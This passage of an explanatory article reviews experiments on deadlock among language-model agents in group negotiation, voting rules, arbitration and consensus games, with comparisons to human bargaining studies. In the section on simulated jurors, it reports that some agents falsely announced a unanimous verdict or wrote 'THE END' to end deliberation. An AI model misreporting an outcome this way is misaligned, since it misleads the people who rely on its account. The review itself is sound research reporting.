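| The requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The best plan for its own group that will pass | 57 | 47 | 50 |

All three groups would have done better even if the proposer had chosen at random. Always putting the request to a vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games. Ali did not hold votes under either policy, but the voters were consistent enough to leave little doubt about the results.

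The proposer does not seem to have worked out the votes even when it had the counts. It offered the requested plan 17 times and the other compromise 14 times, although the other compromise always gave its own group more. In the remaining 29 games, it offered a plan marked 2 despite the reminder that it needed three votes. As Ali acknowledges, a proposer could succeed by choosing any plan marked 3, without thinking about how the others would vote.

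Other experiments have also found that agents make poor use of what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals. They often conceded without gaining enough on the issues that mattered most to them. Ali's proposer, by contrast, conceded too little.

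In the two-party negotiations by Li and colleagues, the average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. A random choice among acceptable packages would have lost 24.1%, so negotiation did only slightly better than chance. The loss was similar with honest disclosure (19.5%) and strategic disclosure (21.6%), so deception was not the main problem.

A stronger model would probably make fewer offers that cannot pass. According to Qwen, its developer, Qwen3-Next-80B activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time and works only in a "non-thinking" mode, so it does not reason at length before answering. Finding a plan that can pass requires a few comparisons between numbers, which should be easy for current leading models. The 90% deadlock rate is therefore a poor guide to how often they would fail.

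The problem would be harder if the payoffs were private, as members' preferences are in *MIND*. Someone would have to ask every member which plans they would accept, and members would have a reason to answer strategically. With private payoffs, the requester in the published game could gain by falsely reporting that the 47-point compromise was worse than the fallback. If the proposer believed this, the best plan that seemed able to pass would be the requested one, which gives the requester's group 58 points.

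### Why the voters were so consistent

Across the two Qwen experiments, all 75 offers that benefited everyone passed, and the requester vetoed all 165 that would have cost its group points. This record partly reflects how Ali selected the model. To qualify, a model had to make at least 23 of 24 simple decisions correctly and reject all six losing offers on which its vote was decisive. A smaller, 30-billion-parameter model scored 22 and did not qualify. During the games, each voter saw its own group's payoff from the offer next to the fallback payoff. A veto protects a group only if its agent recognises and refuses a bad deal. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning often failed to do this in the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues.

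Ali's voters also had no reason to hold out, because there was only one offer and an agent that rejected a gain would get the fallback for certain. Sarker and colleagues allowed up to 15 proposals, and their agents were much harder to satisfy. In games with two hard bargainers and no trust ratings, when an honest party made a proposal that all four honest parties could accept, it passed only 9% of the time with Gemini and 11% with Grok. The saboteur's opposition explains some of the failures.

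But a second offer might have let Ali's proposer correct its mistake, so it is unclear whether more rounds would have increased or reduced deadlock.

### Majority against unanimity

Ali compared voting rules in a separate experiment, with GPT-4.1 in all three roles. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, the agents chose from eight plans, exactly one of which benefited everyone. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two agents each suggested an alternative, and the proposer then made a final offer. The agents played every game under both rules. Each game had two endings, one in which the proposer saw only the suggested plans and one in which it also saw the messages that came with them. This produced 24 final votes under each rule.

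| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that benefited everyone | 0 | 2 |
| Deals that cost one group points | 15 | 0 |
| No change from the fallback | 9 | 22 |

Under majority rule, most votes produced a deal, but all 15 deals left one group worse off than the fallback would have. With the same offers and votes, a unanimity rule would have blocked all of them.

Across these 12 games and six others in which the groups' interests were aligned, unanimity reduced the share of votes that harmed a group by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 22.2 to 63.9). It also raised the worst-off group's payoff by an average of 5.1 points on a 100-point scale. In the six aligned games, the best plan for everyone passed every time under both rules.

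The veto did little to make the agents look for a compromise. Under unanimity, the proposer offered the one plan that benefited everyone in only 2 of 24 cases, while choosing at random would have produced it about 3 times. None of the other agents' 24 suggestions was for that plan. Showing the proposer the other agents' messages had no clear effect on how much it conceded.

Ali returned to the 12 conflict games under unanimity and asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers. With the standard instructions, it chose the compromise once. It did so nine times when it was shown how many groups would gain and told to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. No one voted on these offers, and the proposer received guidance on how voters behave as well as the counts. But the result suggests that Qwen was not unusual in failing to consider whether an offer could pass.

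### What a veto costs and protects

Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, found that groups of three people also delay more under unanimity and mostly form two-person coalitions under majority. The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, explain the choice between the rules as a trade-off between two kinds of loss. The first is the harm a person can expect from decisions that others push through, which falls as more people must agree and reaches zero under unanimity. The second is the loss from the process of reaching a decision, which includes the value of "bargains that are never made" and rises steeply near unanimity. A rational person choosing a rule in advance would pick the one with the lowest total loss.

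Someone who did not know which of the three groups they would belong to might well choose majority rule in the published game. The 77–33–71 plan would presumably pass by two votes to one, giving them an expected 60.3 points, compared with 56.3 from the requested plan and 41.7 from the fallback. Under unanimity, they could expect 43.0 points without the counts and 48.1 with them if the proposer chose each of these plans as often as Qwen did in the final experiment. When a veto leads to the fallback instead of the 77–33–71 plan, the requester's group gets 9 more points, but the other two groups get 36 and 29 fewer.

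The averages are persuasive only if the groups take turns losing and can bear the losses. A group with unusual needs might be in the minority every time. Its points may also stand for something more important than the other groups' points, which would make the totals misleading. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them, such as taking their property, and to accept easier rules for many other collective decisions. Travellers could likewise keep a veto over health needs and large expenses but choose restaurants by majority vote.

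Buchanan and Tullock expect deadlock because each voter can demand most of the gains in return for their consent. They also expect unanimity to be fairly manageable in small groups. Ali's voters made no such demands, yet groups of three still deadlocked often because one agent controlled the offer and asked for too much. Every group had three agents, so we cannot tell from these experiments how the trade changes with a fourth. Ali also did not test the counts under majority rule, where a plan marked 2 would have enough votes to pass. The counts might then even encourage deals that harm one group.

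How much a veto protects a group also depends on the fallback. If the fallback had given the requester's group 32 points instead of 42, the offer of 33 would have been a small gain, so the requester would have voted yes and the proposer's group would have received its 77 points. Romer and Rosenthal show that, in general, a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. In their model, most voters can be better off if officials may impose some tax without a vote. If voters must approve all taxes, rejecting a budget leaves them with no service, so they will accept a much larger budget than they want.

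A forced fallback can weaken a veto in the same way. Under the rule in *MIND*, a member with a low willingness score can refuse a proposal and end up with an outcome they like even less.

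## Rulemaking talks that an authority can finish

A regulator that wants a new rule can ask the affected parties to negotiate one, then settle any issues they leave open itself. Its decision is a forced fallback that the parties know about in advance. The agents in *MIND*, by contrast, never learned what would follow a deadlock. In experiments from 2026, researchers reminded language-model agents on every turn that an authority would decide any open issues. The talks almost never ended in agreement unless the agents kept a particular kind of notes.

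### Fifteen turns before the regulator decides

Five agents negotiated over a regulation in three settings. In two of them, the agents represented a market regulator, an industry council, two companies and a public-interest group in financial markets. These two settings differed in how the parties' interests aligned. The third used the same five roles in the electricity sector. Each agent had a ranked list of objectives and some red lines. The talks lasted up to 15 turns, or about three per agent. On each turn, the agent was told how many turns had passed and that the authority would settle unresolved issues "based on positions taken".

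An agent could support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and it gave a short reason. The group never held a formal vote. Instead, a fixed program labelled each run by looking at the last ten turns and applying these rules in order:

1. **Breakdown**, if any agent exited.
2. **Consensus**, if at least 80% of the actions were support or concessions, and the latest full round contained nothing else.
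3. **Compromise**, if at least 30% of the actions were concessions and they came from at least two agents.
4. **Authority decision** in the remaining cases.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the basic condition, agents answered directly. In the reasoning condition, they used the model's built-in reasoning mode. In the notes condition, reasoning mode was off, but each agent kept private notes on its own and the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its view of the other parties and the issues still open. The table shows the share of runs that ended in consensus or compromise. The rest ended in an authority decision.

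| Model | Basic | Reasoning | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | no reasoning mode | 71% |

Each figure covers 45 runs, 15 in each setting. The authority made the decision in 314 of 315 runs without the notes, while 141 of 180 runs with the notes ended in agreement. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent, with agreement in 13 of 15 runs about electricity but only 12 of 30 about finance.

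With Gemini, the researchers tried several substitutes for the notes: more room to write, other note templates, a private scratchpad with no headings, and a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained. The authority still decided the outcome of every run. Agents given the summary countered on all 225 turns, so a lack of information about the talks does not explain why they failed to agree.

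A template heading for listing an agent's own concessions may suggest to the agent that it should make some. When the researchers removed the wording about concessions from the template, all ten runs still ended in compromise, so that wording did not cause the compromises. Keeping track of how its position has changed may still encourage an agent to change it.

### Talks that converged without an acceptance

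Some negotiations that ended in a decision by the authority had come fairly close to a deal. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of the 15 electricity runs, forming partial coalitions and trading exemptions. But across all 15 runs they supported a proposal 41 times and formally conceded only 8 times. In the closing turns of every run, at least one party was still rejecting another's core demand. The usual obstacle was a clause that would let utilities recover their costs. In one run, a company backed another's plan to protect safety-critical operations. The public-interest agent used the final turn to strike out the cost clause but kept the plan's operational core.

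By contrast, GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning countered on every turn of every run in all three settings. Both patterns received the same label, although an authority that has to settle one disputed clause has much less to decide than one that has to settle the whole rule.

The labelling program can also be oddly lenient or strict. If the last ten turns contain seven expressions of support and three counterproposals, it labels the outcome an authority decision, because support is below 80% and nobody conceded. Three concessions from two agents and seven counterproposals would count as a compromise, even if the other three parties still objected. "Agreement" here is therefore looser than in *MIND*, where voluntary agreements had to pass a vote. The gap between the conditions is far too large for these labelling rules to explain, and it persisted under all nine combinations of thresholds that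 the researchers tried.

Formatting errors don't explain it either. The program treated unreadable answers as opposition, which could have blocked some deals. But when the researchers counted them all as concessions, at most 3 of the 15 runs in any reasoning group became agreements.

### Best moves and plausible behaviour

The researchers wanted to know whether models can stand in for people in policy simulations. They distinguish a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people plausibly do, including hesitating, conceding late and settling for an imperfect deal. Companies build reasoning modes to make models better solvers, and the researchers argue that this doesn't ensure that the models become better samplers. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's transcripts became varied enough to pass a check for varied behaviour, but the endings did not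 change.

Stronger reasoning did not produce compromise where it was missing, but these results don't show that it makes agents less willing to compromise. Agreement was already at or near zero without stronger reasoning, so it had little or no room to fall. In one financial setting, DeepSeek's agents agreed in 12 of 15 runs with reasoning and notes and in 14 of 15 with notes alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

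It is also unclear whether the agents that refused deals were playing well. They had objectives but no score sheets, so nobody can calculate whether a party would have done better by accepting a deal or by waiting for the authority to rule. A single counterproposal is easy to defend, but fifteen in a row leave the decision to the authority. An agent playing well would compare the available deal with the ruling it expects, and the experiment did not measure whether the models did this.

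That comparison matters more for an agent that represents someone than for one that simulates someone, because a member does not need its agent to hesitate realistically. The notes may have led some agents to concede more than their parties would have wanted. The researchers do not consider near-universal compromise realistic, and they ran no human groups for comparison.

Some very simple programs did better than the models without notes. One conceded on turn *t* with probability

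(*t* / 15)^β

where each agent drew its own β between 0.5 and 3. With β = 2, the chance of conceding is 11% on turn 5 and 44% on turn 10. Once such an agent had softened twice and seen two others soften, it supported the deal. Groups of these programs agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Another program conceded only after somebody else had, and its groups never agreed, although some softening occurred in 10 of their 15 runs. Someone has to move first, and the language models mostly waited.

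The programs' success also shows that agreement was possible under the threat of an authority decision. The threat may still have made agreement less likely, but these conditions can't show whether it did, because the deadline rule was essentially the same in all of them. One variation described the authority's role more clearly, and none removed it. Measuring the effect would require running the note-keeping agents twice, once with an authority that decides after a deadlock and once with no rule for what follows a deadlock. Economists have made this comparison with people.

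### Arbitration and the chilling effect

An arbitrator is an outside party with the power to impose a binding settlement. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any outcome. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a last offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. American baseball settles salary disputes this way.

Conventional arbitration can discourage concessions because arbitrators may split the difference between the two sides' positions. Economists call this the chilling effect. Suppose two parties are dividing £100. One demands £80, and the other offers £40. An arbitrator who takes the midpoint awards the first party £60. If that party had lowered its demand to £70, it would have received £55, so it would have lost 50p for each pound it conceded. Both sides then do best by conceding nothing before the arbitrator steps in.

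Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, was proposed in 1966 to reward moderate offers rather than extreme ones. If one party demands £80, the other offers £40, and the arbitrator thinks £55 is fair, the £40 offer wins because it is closer. A demand of £65 would have won, and the first party would have received £25 more. In theory, both sides make reasonable offers and may then find they can settle without the arbitrator.

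The authority in the rulemaking talks resembled a conventional arbitrator, since it could choose any outcome and would consider the parties' positions. But it was also one of the five parties, which an arbitrator should never be. The regulator's agent had even less reason than the others to compromise.

### Dispute rates with and without an arbitrator

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money. In some rounds, both sides lost everything if they failed to agree. In others, a computer acting as arbitrator made an award. Disputes were much rarer when they meant losing everything. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, gives the rates as 11.2% without arbitration and 33.8% with conventional arbitration.

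*Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) found a similar gap, but with different people in the two conditions. Everyone in the earlier experiment had bargained without arbitration first, which might have affected how they behaved once an arbitrator was available. Kritikos then replaced the computer with human arbitrators and tested final offers. The table shows how often bargainers failed to settle by themselves.

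| Experiment | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | 11.2% | 33.8% | at least as high as conventional |
| Bolton and Katok, rounds 1–6 | 18.0% | 36.7% | not tested |
| Bolton and Katok, rounds 7–12 | 6.7% | 22.0% | not tested |
| Kritikos | 8% | 34% | 14% |

Conventional arbitration raised the dispute rate in all three experiments, by 15 to 26 percentage points. This is good evidence that people settle less often when someone else will decide, but weaker evidence for the chilling effect. A simpler explanation is that both sides lose everything if negotiation fails without an arbitrator but lose little if there is one, so they have less reason to agree.

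Kritikos points out that the first two experiments could not have detected chilling in its original sense. Their computer arbitrators drew awards at random, regardless of the bargainers' demands, so nobody could gain a better award by holding out for more. Disputes still rose.

### When refusing becomes cheap

In Bolton and Katok's experiment, the same 50 pairs divided 100 chips in each of 12 rounds. Both people in a pair proposed a division at the same time. If the proposals differed, each person saw the other's and chose whether to accept it or hold to their own. If both accepted, a coin flip decided between the proposals. If both held, half of the pairs got nothing, and the rest went to arbitration. The arbitrator gave each side the same amount, an average of 45 chips and never more than 50, so neither side could get more from arbitration than from an even split.

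Suppose one person proposes 50–50 and the partner demands 60. The first person's choice then looks like this:

| First person's choice | If the partner accepts | If the partner holds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the partner's proposal | 45 on average | 40 |
| Hold, without arbitration | 50 | 0 |
| Hold, with arbitration | 50 | 45 on average |

Without arbitration, holding firm is the better choice on average only if the partner is more than 89% likely to back down, but with arbitration it is better whatever the partner does. An arbitrator therefore protects a moderate person from an unreasonable demand, and some of the extra disputes come from people who used that protection. When the two proposals almost matched, the person closer to an even split held firm an estimated 67% of the time without arbitration and 82% with it.

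The partner has no such reason to hold firm. Anyone who demands 60 and expects the other side to hold firm would get 50 by accepting and only about 45 from the arbitrator. Yet the rate of holding firm also rose, from 13% to 31%, among people who were further from an even split.

Arbitration hardly affected the opening proposals, which were 19.9 chips apart on average without it and about 20 with it. But each dispute narrowed the gap in later rounds by about 9 chips without arbitration and only about 2 with it. Bolton and Katok call this a narcotic effect, because people learn to settle more slowly when they have an easy fallback. They still learned, and the dispute rate fell by 40% between the first and second halves of the session.

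Field evidence also suggests that the effect can fade. Bolton and Katok cite a study of police and firefighters in New Jersey, whose contract talks could end in arbitration. Between 1978 and 1987, the two sides increasingly reached agreement without an arbitrator's award. Friends or colleagues who use agents repeatedly might improve in the same way, but only if they or their agents remember earlier disputes.

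Pairs with arbitration had more disputes but still earned more, assuming every voluntary deal shared out all 100 chips, as nearly all the proposals did. They averaged 96 chips between them in the early rounds and 98 in the later ones, compared with 82 and 93 for pairs without arbitration, because they lost only about 10 chips in a dispute. At the observed dispute rates, people would have been better off without the arbitrator only if it had wasted more than about half of the chips in each early dispute, or 30% in each later one. In the restaurant example from *MIND*, the fallback gave up 43% of the available satisfaction. Whether a forced fallback leaves people better off therefore depends on how good its decisions are and how often agents fail to agree.

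### Arbitrators who reward high demands

Kritikos recruited 300 students as bargainers, with 50 pairs in each condition, and 20 graduate students as arbitrators. The pairs took turns proposing how to divide 259 units, worth €13.25. Each proposal from the third on reduced the sum by 10 units, as did calling the arbitrator. Arbitrators saw the full record of offers.

Conventional arbitration led to disputes in 34% of pairs, and final-offer arbitration in only 14%. The awards probably explain the difference; cost cannot, because both kinds of arbitration cost the same. Of the 17 conventional disputes, 12 involved one person with a high opening claim and one with a lower claim. In 11 of those 12, the arbitrator gave more than half to the person with the higher claim, who received an average of 151 units. Final-offer arbitrators chose the offer closer to an equal split in all seven of their disputes.

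The bargainers seem to have anticipated this. The median opening claim was 165 units without arbitration, 170 with final-offer arbitration and 190 with conventional arbitration. This is the chilling effect that critics described, and it appeared when the arbitrators were people a bargainer might hope to influence.

The final-offer result is the main evidence in these experiments that a forced fallback does not necessarily discourage settlement. The rise from 8% to 14% was not statistically significant. But with only 50 pairs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change is roughly −6 to +18 points, so a considerable increase remains possible.

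The fallback also changed what people agreed to. Even splits rose to 80% under final-offer arbitration, from less than half without an arbitrator. Kritikos concludes that bargainers were adjusting to the award they expected. An even split suits two strangers dividing cash, but when members have different needs, pressure to match the arbitrator's idea of fairness could prevent the trades that make negotiation worthwhile.

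### Optimism and the timing of the last offer

Other experiments have found no advantage for final offers. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, Dickinson (2004) had 48 pairs bargain over $2 in each of 20 rounds, with a computer as arbitrator. Pairs had more disputes under every form of arbitration than under none, and somewhat more under final-offer than under conventional arbitration. The difference between final-offer and conventional arbitration was statistically significant in a simple analysis, but not after controlling for each pair's characteristics and history.

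Dickinson suggests that both sides are too optimistic about the arbitrator. In related experiments, 30 pairs saw samples of past decisions that favoured neither side, and then predicted what the arbitrator would consider fair. On average, one side predicted it would get $1.17 and the other predicted it would get $1.12, which adds up to $2.29 from a $2 sum. Language-model agents could make the same mistake, since the models Li and colleagues tested tended to read their own priorities into other people's messages.

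Timing may matter as much as the type of arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) tested two versions of final-offer arbitration. When the parties could still settle after seeing each other's final offers, the dispute rate was 4 points lower than under conventional arbitration. When they could settle only before submitting those offers, it was 15 points higher. Most earlier experiments had used the second version, although standard arbitration rules in the United States call for the first. Agents could easily follow the first version too. Each would file a final offer, and the group would then get one more round to agree.

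That experiment also illustrates how a deadlock can follow from sensible play when one side knows more. One party has a strong case one time in three, and only that party knows whether it does. The other party makes a single settlement offer. An offer of $3.00 satisfies everyone. An offer of $1.00 satisfies only those with weak cases, and arbitration against a strong case costs an average of $4.50 including fees. The expected cost of the low offer is

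(2/3 × $1.00) + (1/3 × $4.50) = $2.17

which is less than $3.00. A party that wants to pay as little as possible should therefore make the low offer and accept a dispute one time in three. Neither optimism nor a wish to impress the arbitrator plays any part in this. Members who keep their preferences private create the same problem for their agents.

One simple remedy is to recommend a settlement before the binding decision. In the review *Alternative dispute resolution*, Dickinson (2014) reports that disputes became rarer when bargainers first received a non-binding suggestion, even if the arbitrator later ignored it. This was probably because the suggestion corrected inflated hopes and gave both sides an obvious settlement to agree on. A group of agents could receive such a suggestion before the last round. It would need to be a compromise, because a preview of the actual decision could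 encourage the side it favors to hold out.

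## Deadlock among agents with nothing to lose

In the negotiations described so far, the parties usually wanted different things, so conflicts of interest could have caused the deadlocks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents also deadlock without such conflicts. They gave groups of agents a task in which no agent preferred any particular outcome. Each group had to settle on one number, which could be any of its agents' starting numbers. More than half of the groups failed the task.

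### Settling on one number

Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all the agents propose a number at the same time and give a short public reason. They look at the proposals and vote to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It has three possible outcomes:

- a valid agreement, if the agents stop while they all hold the same number and at least one of them started with it
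- an invalid agreement, if they stop while holding different numbers, or a number that nobody started with
- a timeout, if 50 rounds pass without enough votes to stop.

A timeout is a deadlock, but unlike in earlier experiments, the agents vote on whether they have already agreed. A group could in principle converge on a number and still time out because too few agents detected the agreement.

Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without saboteurs, in groups of four, eight and sixteen.

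| Games | Share ending in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

Most of the failures were timeouts. Both models are small, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one succeeded more than four times as often. The overall figure of 41.6% averages a fairly competent model and a poor one, and is weak evidence about current leading models.

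Group size had a smaller effect. If the games were spread evenly across group sizes, groups of eight must have succeeded about 45% of the time, so nearly all of the fall in success rate came between eight and sixteen agents. With 200 games at each size, the 95% confidence interval for the whole fall would be roughly 4 to 23 percentage points. However, Berdoz and colleagues also report 25 runs per configuration, which would total only 300 games, and the interval would then just include zero.

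The warning about saboteurs was false in all of these games, but with it the larger model scored 16 points lower and took roughly twice as long to converge. The version without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest and added "trust them!", so some of the difference may come from the reassurance. A real saboteur did far more damage. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to a group of eight honest agents, the success rate collapsed, again mainly because of timeouts.

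### Too willing to change

A fixed rule would solve this game in two rounds. Every agent would propose its starting number in the first round and the lowest of those numbers in the second. A random draw, like the one that settled the robots' disputes over destinations, would also work. Neither method would leave any agent worse off, because no agent prefers one number to another.

The agents had no such rule. Their instructions were to look for the number that most agents were proposing, but a group of four starts with four different numbers almost nine times in ten. Trying to be helpful can then prevent agreement. If one agent switches from 12 to its neighbour's 30 while the neighbour switches from 30 to 12, they still disagree.

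Berdoz and colleagues don't show how often this happened, but Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found similar restlessness in a related game. Players who can't communicate each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Suppose three players' total is 30 too high. They hit the target if each subtracts 10, but land 60 below it if each subtracts the full 30.

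When players learned the size of the error, groups of models changed their total by about 139% of the correction needed, on average, and groups of people by about 77%. The models also switched numbers much more often. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of the people kept the same number for an entire game, which gave the others something stable to adjust to. None of the models did. A few such players would have helped in this game, although a party that never moves can cause a deadlock in a dispute. The models were older ones, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may be steadier.

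Narrowing the choices also seems to help. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 copies of an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, try to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Without saboteurs, the agents succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. In one comparison, a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before the agents chose again. All ten runs then succeeded, compared with six out of ten without the program. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

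A 3-billion-parameter model did better than Qwen3-8B, but Anand and Pappas set it an easier task. There was no vote to stop, and the final number did not have to be one of the starting numbers. They also told the agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. These rules probably mattered at least as much as the model did.

### Stronger models

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on a simpler choice. Networks of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on either 0 or 1, and each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 99% of the time, and the two weakest models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, succeeded 69% and 67% of the time. So by 2025, good models could almost always agree when no agent preferred either option.

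More recent models can still fail to agree on a harder task. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models on staffing decisions. Each agent held one private fact about the coming week and estimated how many workers the group needed in each of three roles. After ten rounds, Gao counted the group as agreeing if its members' estimates for each role were within one worker of each other.

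In the first task, four agents only had to combine their facts, and 92.9% of groups agreed when the agents explained their estimates to each other. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled, and agreement fell to 41.7%. The second task had both more agents and harder facts, so either or both could have caused the drop.

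Agreement was much lower when agents exchanged only their numbers without giving reasons, at 8.8% in the first task and 15.8% in the second. When agents shared explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents agreed on an accurate answer in all 40 runs of the harder task, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents did so in 38. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in two to five runs each.

Gao never asked the agents to agree and told them that the group's decision would be the median of their estimates, so these disagreements did not cause deadlock. The agents had little reason to resolve their differences. In 30% of the harder runs with explanations, the median was accurate even though the agents still disagreed. This kind of fallback suits questions with a numerical answer and no conflict of interest.

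### Jurors with assigned opinions

Agents may also refuse to give up a position because someone has told them to defend it, even if they gain nothing from winning. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had twelve agents play the jurors from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*. In the film, the jury begins with eleven votes to convict a young man of murder, and the lone dissenter gradually persuades the others to acquit.

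The verdict had to be unanimous. The agents voted after every 12 turns of discussion, and Ersoz recorded a hung jury when three votes in a row brought no change. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended in a hung jury. The table shows the average number of vote changes per run.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard roles and starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
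| Roles without starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The open-minded instruction told jurors to weigh all the evidence and change their position if a counter-argument was sound. It tripled the number of times Llama jurors changed position and had no effect on GPT-4o jurors, but every jury in that condition still hung. The only verdict, an acquittal, came from a Llama jury without assigned starting votes. That jury became unanimous after only six changes, so at least half of its members must have favoured acquittal at the start.

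Each figure in the table averages only three runs. The difference between the models is fairly consistent, but one acquittal in three runs is very weak evidence that removing the starting votes helps juries reach a verdict.

Ersoz suggests that heavier training on human feedback made GPT-4o more rigid. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Ersoz acknowledges that the details of GPT-4o's training are not public. A simpler explanation for much of the deadlock is that the agents acted out the personalities in their instructions, which describe one juror as absolutely certain that the defendant is guilty and the dissenter as unshakeable. Removing the starting votes did not change those personalities.

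The passing threshold was also a major cause of the deadlocks. In the 12 runs with assigned votes, the first vote was always eleven to one, so a majority rule would have produced a conviction immediately. Some Llama agents tried to end the discussion without a verdict. The foreman would announce a unanimous decision that nobody had reached, or write "THE END". A system that relied on the agents' account of the outcome, rather than counting their votes, would have recorded some of these deadlocks as agreements.

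### Forks and larger groups

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found in *DPBench* that deadlock became rarer as the group grew. They used the Dining Philosophers, a classic puzzle from computer science. Agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

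When the group doubled from five agents to ten, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 76.7% to 16.7% with Llama 4 Maverick. The rate for agents that acted at random also fell, from 13.3% to 0%. Each rate comes from only about 30 runs, but the falls for the two models are far too large to be due to chance.

Deadlock here means a circle in which every agent is waiting for a neighbour. There is no proposal to vote on and no threshold for passing one. The circle closes only if every agent holds exactly one fork, and a single agent can break it by reaching for the fork on the other side or waiting a turn. If each agent chose a side at random, all of them would choose the same side 6.3% of the time in a group of five and 0.2% in a group of ten. Each extra agent is another who can break the circle, unlike under a unanimity rule, where each extra member can block the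 decision.

The two problems also differ in that agents settling on a number must all do the same thing, while agents sharing forks must do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model tend to do well in games where both players should choose the same action, because they reason alike. When they should choose different actions, the same reasoning leads them to pick the same one. Results from Grötschla and colleagues follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 mini agreed on a shared value 99% of the time, but succeeded only 5% of the time when neighbours had to sort themselves into different groups.

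Small changes to the procedure greatly changed how often the philosophers deadlocked. The table gives Gemini's deadlock rates in groups of five when all the agents act at once.

| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5.0% |
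| Rule for which fork to pick up first | 0% |

After one round of messages, the agents know each other's first plans, but they may all change them at the same time. Further rounds let them work out who will go first. The rule gets the same result without discussion by telling half of the agents to start with the left fork and the others with the right. Taking turns also eliminated deadlock for Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.5 agents still failed in 60% of runs, largely because they kept choosing to wait.

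Agents that cannot talk beforehand may each assume that their own habit is the obvious one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game adapted from earlier research. One player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that the second can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. If p is the chance that the second player reads the light correctly, signalling is better than removing the wall only when

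10p − 10(1 − p) > 5

which requires p to be above 75%. With no agreed code, p is about 50%. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Both described their choice as the usual or natural one, and they lost points although they shared every reward.

More capable models were not reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B chose to remove the wall almost every time, while the larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short statement of coordination principles, the agents consistently chose the safe option. People who bring agents from different developers to a negotiation could similarly agree on the procedure first.

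### Agreement among a thousand agents

Under some conditions, very large groups of agents can agree without being told to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) assigned half the agents to each of two meaningless options, named with random letters. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices.

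In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues found that almost every model followed the same formula. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

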